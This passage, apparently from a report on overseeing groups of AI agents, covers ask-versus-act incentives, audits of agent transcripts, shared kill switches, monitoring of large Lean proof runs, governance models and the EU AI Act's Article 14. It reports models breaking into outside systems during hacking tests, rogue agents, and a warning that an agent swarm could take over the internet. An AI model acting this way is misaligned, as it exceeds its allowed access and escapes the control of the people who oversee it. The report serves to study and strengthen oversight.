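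The best combination by far is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But the agent acting and the human trusting is also a Nash equilibrium, because asking and overseeing are each a waste of effort without the other. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever all unsafe actions can be avoided, the least burdensome way of avoiding them is stable: neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior in a way that keeps things safe. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this solution.

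In the experiments, training did find good combinations. The first used a simulated agent whose usual route crossed lava in three places. The overseer knew only which moves were immediately dangerous and picked a safe one at random. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching the lava, with the agent asking and the overseer overseeing in about 28% of steps.

They then trained two copies of a language model on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One copy played the agent and the other played the human overseer. In risky situations, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer checked 99.8% of the time. In safe situations, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. Overman and Bayati have not yet tested the method with human overseers, who get tired and have other work to do. If agents at the engineer's company asked about even 3.9% of their 20,000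 mostly safe daily actions, reviewers would receive about 780 questions a day, nearly four times as many as they can handle.

### When more autonomy does no harm

Overman and Bayati also prove that under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the person worse off. The first condition is that the agent and the person have a part of their payoffs in common, called the potential and written Φ:

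- agent's payoff = Φ + a part that depends only on what the person does
- person's payoff = Φ + a part that depends only on what the agent does

The other condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that the person's separate part does not fall when the agent stops asking.

For example, suppose the deployer gains 2 points by releasing code without asking. The engineer's behaviour has not changed, so the whole gain must come from Φ, and she gains those 2 points as well. If she also saves attention worth 1 point, she is 3 points better off. But if the questions were worth 3 points to her because they kept her familiar with the product, she loses 1 point overall and the theorem does not apply. An overseer who needs practice to stay competent could easily be in this position.

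A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same payoff. The theorem is then almost obvious, because whatever is good for one is good for the other, and the difficulty lies in building an agent whose reward matches what the person values. Overman and Bayati calculate how much a mismatch could cost. If each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most *κ* points per step, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, then an agent that gains by acting without asking costs the person at most:

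4*κ* / (1 − *γ*)

With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 40 points, close to the 50 points for an unsafe action. The actual loss might be far smaller, but the guarantee is weak unless the match is very good.

For groups of agents, Overman and Bayati only conjecture that the guarantee could still hold if all the agents and people shared a potential. Part of the argument does carry over. If one agent at a time stops asking, and both conditions hold for each agent, then a change that benefits the agent making it cannot harm the person.

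The argument fails when several agents change at once. Suppose two deployers share the engineer's payoff. Everyone gets 0 if both ask, gets 1 if only one acts, and loses 5 if both act, because their releases conflict. Each deployer would gain by acting while the other asks, but if both reason this way at the same moment, both act and the engineer loses 5. Copies of one model are especially likely to do this. A shared payoff also doesn't help if the agents disagree about what their actions are worth, so a group can fail to be corrigible even though each member defers. Agents that belong to rival companies may have no potential in common with the engineer.

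The model also uses a fixed penalty for asking a question. But when 1,000 agents compete for 200 checks, each unnecessary question may leave a necessary one unanswered. Agents should therefore have instructions for when nobody replies. Waiting is the safe choice for most actions, but an agent halfway through moving customers' data may need to finish or undo the move.

### Records that nobody searched

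Auditors can find only what is in the records they search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while gathering files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

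A larger random sample of the 141,000 transcripts would not have helped, because the missing ones were not among them. Auditors therefore need a complete list of what the agents did, drawn up independently of the search. For example, they could compare the number of transcripts with the number of tests the company's computers ran.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At 200 transcripts a day, people would have needed 126 years to read what Claude reviewed. People can check only a small part of a model's work at this scale, so they should include some transcripts that the model cleared as well as those it flagged.

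### A switch for the whole group

To stop a group of agents, people must notice the problem, know which agents belong to the group, and control something they all need. OpenAI failed at the first step in July. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the company detected unusual activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

Switching off agents one at a time is too slow if the others can continue their work or start new subagents. Cutting off a shared resource, such as access to the model, is safer, as is keeping the switch where no agent can change it. The person on duty also needs permission to use it without calling a meeting. If an unnecessary stop costs $10,000 in lost work and a real incident would cost $5 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real incident is above 0.2%, provided the stop would prevent the damage.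 Staff are more likely to act on a weak warning if they can resume the work afterwards.

A switch also cannot reverse a payment, and it stops only agents that still depend on machines the company controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet using a network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK. Even if his forecast is too pessimistic, people need to be able to stop a group of agents before it spreads to machines they don't control.

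### From dozens of agents to a thousand

Two Anthropic projects show how much daily direction people can hand over to AI agents when a computer can check the result. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a formal proof in Lean of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2). The proof was 13 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second would take a person about 450 eight-hour days.

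Anthropic reports that the mathematical input from people consisted of occasional instructions about priorities from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as asking the agents to finish a certain intermediate theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The Prove2Me platform kept a graph of how statements depended on each other, so people could follow the project without reading the proofs. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early.

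People at Anthropic also decided to move the project to Prove2Me, which may have mattered more than any instruction about priorities. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done, and the project succeeded only after the move.

The agents' forecasts were a poor guide for anyone setting priorities. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

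*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 results from the earlier proof. It appointed one lead and 999 helpers but did not tell them how to organise the work. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was a seventh as long as the first.

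The lead now set the priorities. The Russian technology site iXBT gives details in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). After about 27 minutes, the lead postponed 47 statements that helpers considered too hard and moved almost all the helpers to ten others. Helpers later began creating and taking on subtasks without waiting for the lead. Near the end, the lead sent about 750 helpers to the hardest statement, although an agent had earlier estimated the chance of proving it at below 1%. The helpers split the statement into 2,418 subtasks and proved it.

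People made their main decisions before the run began. They chose the goal, blocked the agents' internet access, and set up a classifier to check every command and file edit before it took effect. A separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. All the agents reached the model, the shared code and the database through a single gateway, so Anthropic could cut them off there.

The second run was faster, but the second team had a newer model and a head start, so this does not show that the researcher had been slowing the agents down. Proofs are also unusually easy to oversee. Lean checked every step, and in the first run another program confirmed that the final statement was the intended theorem, a check that DeepMind's faulty grader had not fully performed. The engineer has no equivalent for a software release, which can pass every test and still harm customers. Her company would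 have to keep more of the decisions during the work, especially those it could not reverse.

### One organisation, several, or none in charge

Anthropic controlled every agent and every machine in these runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of multi-agent system by the minimum governance their agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Each step away from singular governance reduces what an organisation's people can do.

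| | One organisation | Several with agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | It can require approval for any agent's actions | Each controls its own agents, and the rules may add joint approvals | It can approve only what its own agents do |
| **Escalation** | An agent can reach someone with authority over the whole job | The rules must name who decides across organisations | There may be nobody to ask about the other agents |
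| **Audit** | It can collect complete records | It depends on what the others agree to share | It has its own records and whatever is public |
| **Stopping** | It can halt every agent | It can halt its own, and the platform may be able to halt the rest | It can only withdraw its own agents |

If a cloud company runs the deployer agent, the engineer can stop her writer and reviewer agents, but the deployer may still carry out their last instruction. The two companies should agree in advance on who can pause a release, how quickly the other must respond, and which logs she can see. If her agent buys software from unknown agents on the internet, she cannot make such an agreement with them, but she can limit how much her agent spends and what information it reveals.

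Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through a group of agents faster than people can intervene. They recommend moving oversight toward automatic limits and other controls that work at scale. They also want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent, the process it carries out and the limits on it. Under federated governance, this might still leave nobody responsible for what the agents do together, so the agreed rules should assign that responsibility too.

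### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The developer builds them into the system or specifies them for the organisation that will use it.

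Overseers must understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

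These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. They would probably not cover the engineer's team, because writing ordinary software is not one of the high-risk uses.

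Article 14 would probably cover a group of agents that screened job applicants, but it would leave some questions unanswered. Suppose one agent collects the applications, a second ranks them and a third sends the rejections, and each comes from a different company. If the law treats them as three systems, each could have its own overseer and stop button while nobody sees how an error by the first agent leads to a rejection by the third. If it treats them as one, somebody has to be responsible for the whole, though perhaps none of the three companies designed it.

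The requirement to halt the system in a safe state is also harder to interpret. Stopping the ranking agent does not make the system safe if the third agent keeps sending rejections based on the old list. Article 14 sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee and no minimum share of decisions that people must check. A company whose reviewers read 1% of the decisions could argue that this is enough for the risk, and a regulator could disagree. Sorting the decisions by stakes would not help much here, because every rejection matters to the person who receives it.
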